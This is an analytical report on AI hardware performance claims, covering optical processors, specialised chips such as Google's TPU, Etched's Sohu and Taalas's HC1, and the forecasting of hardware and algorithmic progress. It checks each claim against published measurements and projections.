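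Hamerly and colleagues made a more detailed projection for another optical design, which would send both the inputs and the weights as pulses of light and multiply them in the detectors. For one multiplication and the addition that follows it, GPUs of the time needed 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the best digital AI chips about 1. The optical design could go as low as 0.00000005 picojoules, a limit set by the noise of light itself.

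Hamerly and colleagues did not expect a real device to get near that limit. Amplifying an output, digitising it, processing it and turning it back into light would take a few picojoules per neuron. They divided this energy by the neuron's number of inputs and expected less than 0.001 picojoules per multiplication "with present technology". If "a few" means 3, each neuron would need more than 3,000 inputs to achieve this. The machine would also use energy to generate the weights as light, and they proposed spreading that energy over many examples processed at once.

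### The processors of 2025

Nature published measurements from two large optical processors in April 2025, one by the American company Lightmatter and the other by Lightelligence, which Shen founded in 2017.

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports a processor that performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. The processor has four optical cores, each handling a 128 × 128 matrix, and ran standard networks for recognising images and processing text. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who work for Lightelligence, write in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a set of small images, without retraining. Precision was therefore less of a problem than critics of analogue computing might expect. Lightmatter achieved this accuracy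 by scaling groups of numbers together and amplifying the outputs before digitising them.

The energy figures are much less impressive, at about 2.4 picojoules per multiplication. That is more than twice what the best digital AI chips needed in 2018 and 2,400 times the level Hamerly and colleagues had thought possible. The A100, a GPU from 2020, needs about 5 picojoules per multiplication at its 400-watt rating and 150 trillion operations per second, though it computes more precisely. It had therefore already reduced the possible saving from Shen's factor of 1,000 to about 2.

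Lightmatter's processor is a test of optical computing in general, not of Hamerly's design, which the company did not build. Accounts differ on how much of the processor's computation is optical. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes the cores as networks of interferometers, while Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues report that light only distributes the inputs and that electronics apply the weights and add up the results.

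Their figures for individual components still allow a rough breakdown of the gap. At a billion samples per second, converting an 8-bit number to a voltage takes about 4 picojoules, converting it back takes another 4, and amplifying the detector's weak signal takes 30. The total is 38 picojoules per neuron, whereas Hamerly and colleagues had assumed a few.

| Assumption | Picojoules per multiplication | Increase |
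|---|---|---|
| 3 picojoules per neuron, 3,000 inputs | 0.001 | |
| 128 inputs instead of 3,000 | 0.023 | 23 times |
| 38 picojoules per neuron instead of 3 | 0.3 | 13 times |
| Lightmatter's whole processor | 2.4 | 8 times |

Array size is the largest factor, as it was for Hermes, followed by conversion. Using 4-bit numbers would save nearly all the energy used by the two converters, but only about a fifth of the 38 picojoules unless the amplifiers could also be simplified. The last factor covers several things that the measurements don't separate: the lasers, the digital control circuits, any memory on the processor and the circuits that stabilise its roughly one million optical components.

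Total power also depends on which components are counted. Lasers that can be attached to silicon chips turn only about 9% of their electricity into light, and the best separate lasers about 35%. Making 1.6 watts of light takes 5 to 18 watts of electricity, which could raise the total by up to a fifth. Each Lightmatter server also has two ordinary processors for up to eight optical ones.

Memory traffic limits the gain from improving the multiplier. Lightmatter estimates that memory access and data movement use at least as much energy in AI work as computation does. If they use half the total, then by Amdahl's law even multiplication that used no energy could only halve it. The company has since turned to optical connections between chips, which address data movement.

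Lightelligence built its processor, PACE, to respond quickly. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) report in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* that it completes a cycle in as little as 3 nanoseconds. Liu and colleagues give its matrix size as 64 × 64 and its average precision as 7.61 bits. At a billion cycles per second, it can do about 8 trillion operations per second, an eighth of Lightmatter's total. The team tested it on Ising problems, which involve finding the best arrangement of many interacting parts. The solver feeds each result into the next multiplication, so short delays are valuable, and PACE found solutions about 100 times faster than GPUs. This supports the claim that light is fast, but it is hardly evidence about the energy needed to run a neural network.

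### The designers' reply

Liu and colleagues argue that optical processors will compare more favourably as they grow, because throughput and energy efficiency rise quickly with array size while delay rises slowly. Better packaging would also place the optical and electronic parts closer together. The control chips were made with fairly old manufacturing processes, 28 nanometres for PACE and 12 nanometres for Lightmatter's processor, so chips made with newer processes should use less power. Lightmatter adds that AI now often uses 4-bit numbers, and this low precision suits analogue hardware.

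The argument about manufacturing processes is reasonable, since digital rivals get the newest factories. It applies to the electronics, however, and much of the saving in the table would have to come from larger arrays. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues show why those are difficult to build:

- In a mesh of interferometers, each beam passes through up to N + 1 of them and loses about 5% of its light every time. About 3% is left after a 64 × 64 mesh and 0.1% after a 128 × 128 mesh, before counting the light lost by dividing each beam among the outputs.
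- In a crossbar that adds up light with simple couplers, only 1/N² of an input's light reaches each output. At N = 100 that is one part in 10,000.
- In a bank of ring-shaped filters, each input needs its own colour. A typical filter has room for about 100 colours at a billion samples per second, but only 10 at ten billion.

The limit on colours also means that running an array of rings ten times faster would raise the energy per multiplication about fivefold. The energy per neuron would fall from 38 to about 20 picojoules, because each use of the amplifier would be shorter, but the array would have only a tenth as many inputs.

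Even so, arrays have grown. Lightelligence went from four neurons per layer in Shen's first chip to 64 × 64 in 2021, and announced a 128 × 128 card in 2025. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) quotes a *Nature* reviewer who praised PACE for measuring a complete system in a field where "optimistic extrapolations from small-scale demonstrations to large-scale system performance are common".

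### Prototypes and projections in 2026

Two prototypes published in 2026 are far smaller than the processors in Nature. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one with nine inputs and three outputs, and therefore 27 weights. It fits in a standard server rack and works with ordinary AI software. *LightIN* reports 1.92 trillion operations per second at 1.875 picojoules per multiplication, slightly less energy than Lightmatter's processor needs. But its matrices are only 4 × 4, so its inputs have to change tens of billions of times per second to reach that speed. This result doesn't show how much energy a processor of useful size would need.

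A chip with high throughput can also have modest accuracy. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator powered by a Si3N4 microcomb* (2025) reports four times the throughput of Lightmatter's processor, and its network recognised 92.14% of handwritten digits. That was close to the same network's accuracy in software, but the small digital network in Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations reached 98%.

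The more attractive efficiency figures are still projections:

- *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) estimates about 0.0001 picojoules per multiplication for input and output in a future array with 4,096 inputs. Lightmatter's whole processor uses about 24,000 times as much.
- The simulations by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give at most 15 trillion operations per second per watt for rings, 10 for interferometers and 0.4 for optical crossbars. The figure for rings assumes about 100 inputs and a way of holding the weights without continuous power.
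- *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) projects 9.52 trillion operations per second per watt for fixed weights "with appropriate scaling", and 4.60 when both sides of the multiplication keep changing. Language models need the second kind for part of their work.

The 2026 projection for fixed weights is nearly 12 times Lightmatter's measured efficiency, but about equal to the efficiency IBM measured on Hermes, a chip that uses no light.

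Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues suggest using optics for only the first layer of an image-recognition network. That layer needs many multiplications but few weights, because it applies the same weights at thousands of positions in the image. They ran it on an optical multiplier and the later layers on Hermes. The combination classified 97.7% of its test cases correctly, about one percentage point below the digital version.

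## Digital chips designed for one kind of AI model

Digital chips avoid the signal conversion that holds back analogue and optical processors. Their designers save energy and silicon by removing abilities the job doesn't need. A GPU keeps most of them, so it can factor numbers as well as run a neural network. This flexibility requires circuits that fetch instructions, schedule work and move data. Etched, a Californian chip start-up, estimated in 2024 that only 3.3% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100 GPU do matrix multiplication, although much of the rest is memory and wiring that any AI chip needs.

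A tensor processor has a large block of circuits for multiplying matrices and a short list of instructions for using it. Control circuits take up 2% of Google's first tensor processor. Tensor processors can run most neural networks, including kinds that researchers invent after the chip is made. They are little use for anything else, and matrices that don't fit the block leave part of it idle.

A transformer chip is narrower still, because it supports only the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's layers repeat the same sequence of operations, so the chip's designers can remove more control circuits and add more multipliers. The owner can still load the weights of any transformer, but cannot run other kinds of network.

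The most specialised chips have one model's weights built into their circuits. They don't have to fetch weights from memory, which is often the slowest part of running a language model, but the owner can't replace the model without buying a new chip.

### Tokens per second

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Companies usually state a chip's speed in tokens per second, which can mean the speed one user sees or the total for everyone the chip is serving.

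A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, or 8 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Nvidia's H200 GPU can read 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can give one user at most 600 tokens a second. Each token takes two operations per weight, or 16 billion in total. The H200 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for 125,000 tokens, so serving one user leaves more than 99% of that capacity idle.

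Operators therefore process requests from a batch of users together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so 100 users could get 600 tokens per second each, or 60,000 in total. Above about 200 users, arithmetic limits the chip's total output, and each user's speed falls. In practice, this calculation overestimates the speed because the chip also has to read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that is separate for each user. For GPT-3 with 256 users, the cache can take up 512 gigabytes, more than the 350 gigabytes of weights.

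When a chip reads a prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are known in advance, so it can process thousands of them in one pass through the weights, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit from the start.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives measured results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests at once, the system produced 161 tokens per second per user and 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 in total but only 32 per user, and some users waited more than nine seconds for the first token. A company could truthfully advertise either result. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that rates chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as their arithmetic.

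### Google's first tensor processor

Google's first tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a measured reference point for later claims. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It set out to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and had the chip working in its data centres 15 months later.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared Google's TPU with an Nvidia K80 GPU and an Intel Haswell processor, both of which Google used in the same data centres. The tests ran six of Google's own neural networks, which represented 95% of its TPUs' workload. Weighted by how often Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Google was measuring its own chip, but the paper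 reports the measurements in unusual detail.

The TPU was 60 times as fast as the K80 GPU on one network but no faster on another. It reached 93% of its peak arithmetic rate on its best network but only 23% on average, mostly because its memory was too slow to keep the multipliers supplied with data. The TPU also used 8-bit whole numbers, while the K80's rated speed was for floating-point numbers, so part of the gain came from lower precision.

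The TPU's lead over the GPU also depended on the response time allowed. For the most thoroughly documented network, Google's developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet this limit, the GPU had to use batches of 16, while the TPU could use batches of 200 and was 16.7 times as fast. If both chips could take slightly longer and use larger batches, the TPU would be only 7.7 times as fast.

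Google didn't publish what it paid for the chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used power consumption as a substitute for cost. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a GPU server. If power is a fair substitute, the chip beat its tenfold target, and the optimism factor was about 0.7. Google's designers misjudged some of the work, since some people had suggested in 2014 that large batches would be acceptable and response-time limits would be looser, but the chip had enough spare arithmetic capacity to do well anyway.

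The team also used a performance model to estimate how fast the TPU would have been with the K80's faster type of memory. For the existing chip, the model's predictions differed from measurements by 8% on average, close to the 7% difference for Anton. The model predicted that the improved TPU would be about 30 to 50 times as fast as the GPU and the Intel processor. It also predicted that a matrix block with four times as many multipliers would slightly reduce average performance.

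### Three later claims

Later claims for more specialised chips all have weaker evidence than the claims for the TPU. The three claims below come from a university design, a start-up's announcement and a working demonstrator.

| | Chiplet Cloud (2023) | Sohu (2024) | HC1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Tokens 97 times cheaper | 500,000 tokens per second from eight chips | 17,000 tokens per second per user |
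| Baseline | Rented Nvidia A100s | 25,000 from eight H100s | Cerebras, about a ninth as fast |
| Model | GPT-3 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Precision | 16 bits | 8 bits | 3 and 6 bits |
| Origin of the figure | Designers' simulation | Company's projection | Company's measurement |
| Status in late 2026 | Not known to have been built | Company has shipped a chip but published no speed | Demonstrator works; AMD owns the company |

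### Where Chiplet Cloud's factor of 97 came from

Peng, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Chiplet Cloud*, designed a system that would keep a model's weights and cache entirely in SRAM, a fast but bulky on-chip memory. Their cheapest design for GPT-3 had 13,056 small chips in 96 servers. They estimated that buying and running it would cost $0.161 per million tokens, 106 times less than renting A100 GPUs, or 97 times less with the one-time design cost included. For PaLM, a larger language model, they estimated a cost 18 times lower than renting Google's TPU v4, also with the design cost included.

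Most of the gain over TPUs came from owning the chips rather than from the new design. Peng and colleagues also calculated what A100s and TPUs would cost someone who could manufacture them instead of renting them. This saved a factor of 12.7 for the GPU and 12.4 for the TPU. Without that saving, the new design is 8.3 times cheaper than the GPU and only 1.6 times cheaper than the TPU. The abstract's figure of 3.7 times for the TPU applies to batches of four, which leave most of a TPU idle. The calculation omits the liquid cooling and advanced packaging that GPUs and TPUs need, so it overstates the gain from ownership and understates the gain from the design.

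The result also depends on very high demand. Peng and colleagues assumed a one-time cost of $35 million and enough demand to add 500 tokens to every Google search, or about 50 million tokens per second. Hardware and electricity would cost about $377 million over the servers' assumed life of 18 months, so the one-time cost would add little to the total. At a hundredth of that demand, the one-time cost would be nine times the cost of hardware and electricity, and the gain over rented GPUs would fall from 97-fold to about 10-fold. If the one-time cost were $500 million, the figure reported for designing OpenAI's first chip, the gain at full demand would be about 46-fold.

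Peng and colleagues gave a range of 66 to 129 times for the GPU comparison, which they got by varying the rental price and the one-time cost by 30%. The range doesn't account for errors in the simulated speed or the size of the circuits, which caused much of the trouble in earlier projections. However, they laid out the memory in detail for an older 12-nanometre process and scaled the result to 7 nanometres, so their memory estimate had a firmer basis than TWIRL's assumed transistor counts.

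A similar memory arrangement works in a chip that Nvidia acquired from the start-up Groq. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and no external memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion weights, about four times the next-fastest public service. The test sent one request at a time to a private system, while the rival services were also handling other customers. The result supports the claim that SRAM is fast, but it doesn't test Peng and colleagues' claim that SRAM is cheap. Just holding the model takes about 62 of these chips.

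### Sohu's half a million tokens

Etched announced Sohu in June 2024 as the first chip specialised for transformers. It claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. TechPowerUp (2024) reports 25,000 for eight of Nvidia's H100s and 43,000 for eight of its newer B200s, so Etched was projecting a speed 20 times that of the H100s and about 12 times that of the B200s. Etched had only estimated its B200 figures.

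Etched's Sohu figure must have been a projection from the design, although the company called its results benchmarks, because its first chips left the factory in early 2026, according to ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса*.

The announcement contains enough detail to check whether the figure is physically reasonable. The check uses these assumptions:

- The 70 billion weights take up one byte each, and each token requires two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total.
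- Each request has 2,048 tokens of input and 128 of output, as in Etched's test.
- In one pass through the weights, the server reads one user's whole prompt and writes one token for each of 127 other users. This is Etched's own example, and it comes to 2,175 tokens per pass.
- The chips sustain 90% of their peak arithmetic rate, as Etched claimed.

To produce 500,000 tokens per second, the server must perform 70,000 trillion operations per second, or 8,750 trillion per chip. At 90% utilisation, each chip's peak must be about 9,700 trillion operations per second, or 4.9 times the 8-bit peak of an H100.

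The server would make 230 passes per second, each reading 70 gigabytes of weights and, by Etched's estimate, 72 gigabytes of cache. This requires 4.1 terabytes per second for each chip, within the H200's 4.8. Etched's cache estimate seems to count 64 layers, but the model has 80. Correcting this raises the requirement to 4.6 terabytes per second, which is still achievable, so memory bandwidth doesn't rule out the claim. The ambitious part is the arithmetic rate.

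The calculation also shows that the 500,000 tokens per second must include input. If the figures counted only output, each H100 in the baseline would have to do 7,400 trillion operations per second, nearly four times its peak. Only one token in 17 is output, so the Sohu server would generate about 29,000 output tokens per second, or 230 for each user.

Sohu's claimed factor of 20 over the H100 combines a 4.9 times higher peak with higher utilisation. The H100 baseline works out at 22% of peak, so raising utilisation to 90% gives a factor of 4.1. Few chips have sustained such high utilisation on varied work. The first TPU reached it on one network out of six, and Peng and colleagues put the best published utilisation for language models at about 50% on GPUs and 40% on TPUs. At 50% utilisation, Sohu's advantage over the H100 would be a factor of about 11.

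Fitting in the extra multipliers looks possible, since five times as many would take up about 16% of an H100's transistors if Etched's count is right. An electrical engineer in the forum thread *new fast transformer inference asic sohu by etched* thought a gain of 10 to 50 times was reasonable when moving from a programmable chip to a fixed one. That estimate is too high here, because the H100 already has dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication.

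Power is a more serious problem, because five times the arithmetic would normally need much more electricity and cooling. Etched now advertises circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut that energy to about a quarter. The projected rate would then be much easier to reach, if the circuits still run fast enough.

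### What Etched has shipped

Etched (2026) says it delivered its first rack in July 2026 to Jane Street, a trading firm that is also one of its investors. Jane Street said it had tested the chip and was pleased with the early results, but gave no figures. Etched also reported more than $1 billion in customer contracts. In August, *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд* (2026) noted that buyers still had only the company's claims and the Jane Street installation as evidence. Nobody appears to have published an independent speed test since.

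It is unclear whether the new product is Sohu, the chip Etched announced in 2024. The company wrote then that Sohu would be useless if state-space models, a different kind of network, replaced transformers. It now says its systems run non-transformer designs, and ServerNews lists Mamba, a state-space model, among them. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* still describes the chip as Sohu and as fixed to transformers. Either Etched made the design more flexible or the original description exaggerated how fixed it was. The shipped racks are good evidence that the company can make a working chip, but very weak evidence for the figure of 500,000 tokens per second.

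### One model in the circuits

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into a chip called HC1. It claims more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Taalas ran the test in its own laboratory and also measured Nvidia's B200 itself, but took its figures for Cerebras and two other rivals from Artificial Analysis.

The speed is plausible. An ordinary chip would have to read all the weights 17,000 times a second, which at 8 bits per weight would take 136 terabytes per second, the memory bandwidth of 28 H200s. HC1 avoids these reads, and the arithmetic requires only 272 trillion operations per second, about a seventh of what one H200 can do.

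The comparison with other chips is less certain. beAroundHere reports in *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second* that HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit precision. Such low precision can make a model's answers worse, so a fair test would compare quality as well as speed. HC1's speed advantage is also greatest for a single user. If 17,000 tokens per second is also its total output, an H200 serving a hundred users could in principle produce more tokens in total, though each user would get them far more slowly.

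Other companies' speed claims give a rough idea of how far to trust Taalas's figure for HC1. In 2024 Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens per second on the same model, and Willison (2024) got 1,833 from its public demonstration. Nvidia claimed 10,996 tokens per second for the Groq chip, 3.2 times what Artificial Analysis measured, although the two tests may have used different prompt lengths. Even if Taalas's figure were too high by the same factor, HC1 would still be nearly three times as fast as Cerebras.

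The cost claims for HC1 are harder to assess. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) repeats the claim that HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens, about a thirteenth of the $0.10 Cerebras charges. This seems to compare Taalas's cost with Cerebras's selling price, a problem similar to the one in Chiplet Cloud's comparison with rented GPUs. At $0.0075 per million tokens, a chip running continuously would earn only about $4,000 a year. That would have to cover the chip, its server, its electricity and a share of the design cost, and any idle time would raise the cost per token.

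Taalas has also projected, from a simulation, that a group of chips could run DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, at 12,000 tokens per second per user. At HC1's density, the model would fill about 84 chips, which would have to pass data to one another for every token. Results from HC1 don't test this communication between chips, because its model fits on one chip.

AMD announced in August 2026 that it was buying Taalas. By November it had completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on later conditions, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs but has not named a product or a date. The price shows that AMD thinks the approach has commercial value, though it also covered an engineering team.

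### Whether anyone still wants the model

A specialised chip can meet its projected speed and still be a poor purchase if its owner no longer wants the model it runs. Chip researchers have misjudged demand before. Jouppi and colleagues found that all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading 2016 conference dealt with convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. Convolutional networks made up only 5% of the work on Google's TPUs. The TPU could also run other kinds of network, so Google didn't have to predict correctly how much each kind would be used.

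Making a chip flexible enough to run different transformers may add little to the cost. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, running a language model on chips designed for another raised the cost per token by 10% to 50%. A single design for all eight of their models cost only 16% more on average than eight separate designs. Few people would now build a data centre for GPT-3, but a chip this flexible could run its successors if they used similar operations.

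Etched was right that transformers would remain in demand, but the work they do has changed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long tasks by AI agents now dominate the commercial use of language models. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, and in the paper's benchmark more than 95% of the needed results were already in the cache. If a server could reuse 95% of the prompt in Etched's test, it would process only about 100 input tokens for every 128 it wrote. Most of the arithmetic that Sohu was supposed to speed up would disappear, and reading the weights and cache would matter much more. Etched's new emphasis on memory shared across a whole cluster suits this kind of work better than its 2024 design argument did.

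HC1 carries the greatest risk. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. The owner can adjust the length of text it handles and add small sets of extra weights to adapt it to a task, but cannot change the 8 billion original weights. Making a chip for a different model takes about two months, which is very fast and helps a customer who already knows which model to order, but it doesn't help with chips the customer has already bought. A small model that does one routine job, such as sorting messages, could still be good enough after several years, so such jobs seem a better fit for HC1 than a chatbot whose users expect the newest model.

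## Why hardware progress and algorithmic progress forecast differently

Anyone deciding how long a chip like HC1 will stay useful has to forecast two kinds of progress. Hardware progress means more computation for the same money or energy, with the algorithm unchanged. Algorithmic progress means the same result from less computation, with the hardware unchanged. Forecasters have predicted hardware progress fairly well. Researchers disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress in AI even for past years, with estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

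### Extending a trend or costing a design

Most paper projections derive cost and speed from the parts of one design. A trend forecaster instead collects the cost per unit of performance across many products, works out how fast it has fallen, and assumes it will keep falling at that rate.

A design estimate goes wrong if it leaves out something important, as Shamir's first TWINKLE estimate left out the supporting PCs. Trend forecasts are less prone to this error, because past prices already reflect the usual delays, faulty chips and cancelled projects. If one company's chip fails, its customers buy another company's and the trend continues. For the same reason, a trend doesn't help much in judging whether a particular chip will work.

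Trend forecasts are also easier to test. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tried six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made forecasts from each past year using only earlier data, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes, gave the best forecasts. It assumes that each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost by the same percentage. Moore's law, which in its general form assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year, was almost as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight difference between the two laws.

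Moore's law, which ties progress to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to cumulative production, give similar forecasts because production of almost every technology in the data grew at a steady percentage rate. If a chip sold in small numbers, its successors would improve as fast as other chips under Moore's law, but more slowly than GPUs under Wright's law. The data include too few technologies whose production fell to show which law is right.

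Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that each year's change in cost is an average change plus a random shock, and that later shocks don't undo earlier ones. The typical error in the logarithm of the cost then grows in proportion to

√(τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the record. The τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the average. They tested this on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from just six years of data. The errors grew over time about as predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no clear bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

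The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over the 38 years in the data. By the adjusted formula, about two thirds of forecasts from this record should be within a factor of 1.7 of the actual cost after three years, and within a factor of 2.1 after five. Wiener's 1997 estimate for DES was off by a factor of 39, but Anton's speed projection was off by a factor of only 1.1. A design estimate for a nearly finished chip can therefore be more accurate than a trend forecast, while an early estimate can be far less accurate.

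These backtests call for a little caution, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Their error range therefore suits technologies that are already improving steadily, such as GPUs, but doesn't obviously suit optical processors, which have hardly any record to extend. Technologies that improved faster also had larger errors. For example, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, and its yearly fluctuations were over three times as large as those of transistors.

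Experts don't reliably forecast better than trend models. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which experts and trend models both underestimated how fast costs would fall.

### Performance per dollar of AI chips

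In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, applies the trend method to AI chips. It combined sales and prices for 24 chips and found that a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% range 1.4 to 2.3). The rate seems to hold over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100, from 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year.

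Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who extended the trend from those first 18 months would have missed nearly all of the later gain. This fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that forecasts improve with a longer record.

The rate also depends on what counts as performance, though the range is fairly narrow. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the price of 16-bit arithmetic on data-centre GPUs falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys 43% more each year. If buyers accept lower precision as it becomes available, the price falls by about 41% a year and a dollar buys 69% more.

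Comparing one chip with another on these figures is riskier. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Peng and colleagues' comparison of Chiplet Cloud with rented GPUs had a similar flaw. Epoch AI also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, not measured ones.

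### How much algorithms improve

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* lists the fields as SAT solvers (which solve logic puzzles), chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (an optimisation method), and some kinds of machine learning. The data were noisy, but most gains came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years.

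The six fields in Grace's report may not be typical. AI Impacts, another research group, points out in its summary of the report that mixed integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much. Other optimisation problems had improved less consistently.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covered far more problems and found much more uneven progress. About half of the algorithm families had barely improved, while 14% had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. A designer of special-purpose hardware usually depends on just one family, so an average across all of them would be a poor forecast.

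The gain from a better algorithm also depends on the size of the problem. Computing Community Consortium (2024) gives the example of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, better algorithms cut the work from about n³ steps to about n, a gain of about n². That is a trillionfold gain for a million numbers but a 10,000-fold gain for 100, compared with about 30,000-fold from 30 years of hardware progress. The algorithmic gain is therefore larger than the hardware gain only for lists of more than about 173 numbers.

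Past trends can also mislead forecasters. According to AI Impacts, accuracy gains in various kinds of machine learning had diminished steeply in the decades before 2013, although progress on some image tasks had recently sped up. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have missed the boom in neural networks that followed.

### From 3 to 60 times a year in AI

The lower AI estimates mostly concern pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In 2024 Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and a study of open-model prices estimated about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

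Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure, placing 179 models on a single scale of ability based on 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI's technical governance team published in December 2025. It tracks the least training computation any model had needed to reach each of several levels on an index of model ability. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median level. The weighted average across levels was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title.

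That average depends heavily on one level, where seven months of data imply a 30,000-fold fall per year. Without that level, the same weights give an average fall of about 25-fold per year. The post's author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold, so the title does not fairly summarise the author's view.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, thought the results varied too widely for the method to be reliable. He argued that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained most of the result, but withdrew this argument after the author showed that removing both lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. Shah agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress. For one level of ability, he predicted a roughly 13-fold fall in the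 year to September 2026, with an 80% range of about 4-fold to 63-fold.

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different things. The MIRI figure is for catching up, which means matching an earlier model's ability with less compute. Developers who are catching up know the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on a large one's output. A company trying to build the best model yet has neither advantage. Catch-up progress also looks faster if the first model used more compute than it needed, much as a poor baseline makes a new chip look better.

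The MIRI figure includes training after pre-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Some of this later training teaches models to reason at length before answering. Such a model may need less computation to train but more every time someone uses it, so a measure based only on training can count computation that has moved from training to use as computation saved. Newer models may also do better on the tests partly because their developers trained them with those tests in mind.

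Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training computation needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests most of the progress may come from better training data, in which case "algorithmic" is the wrong word for it.

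### Gains that grow with scale

An algorithm's benefit can also depend on how much computation the model uses. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale and together came to less than a factor of 10. Most of the efficiency gained in pre-training over the last decade came from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

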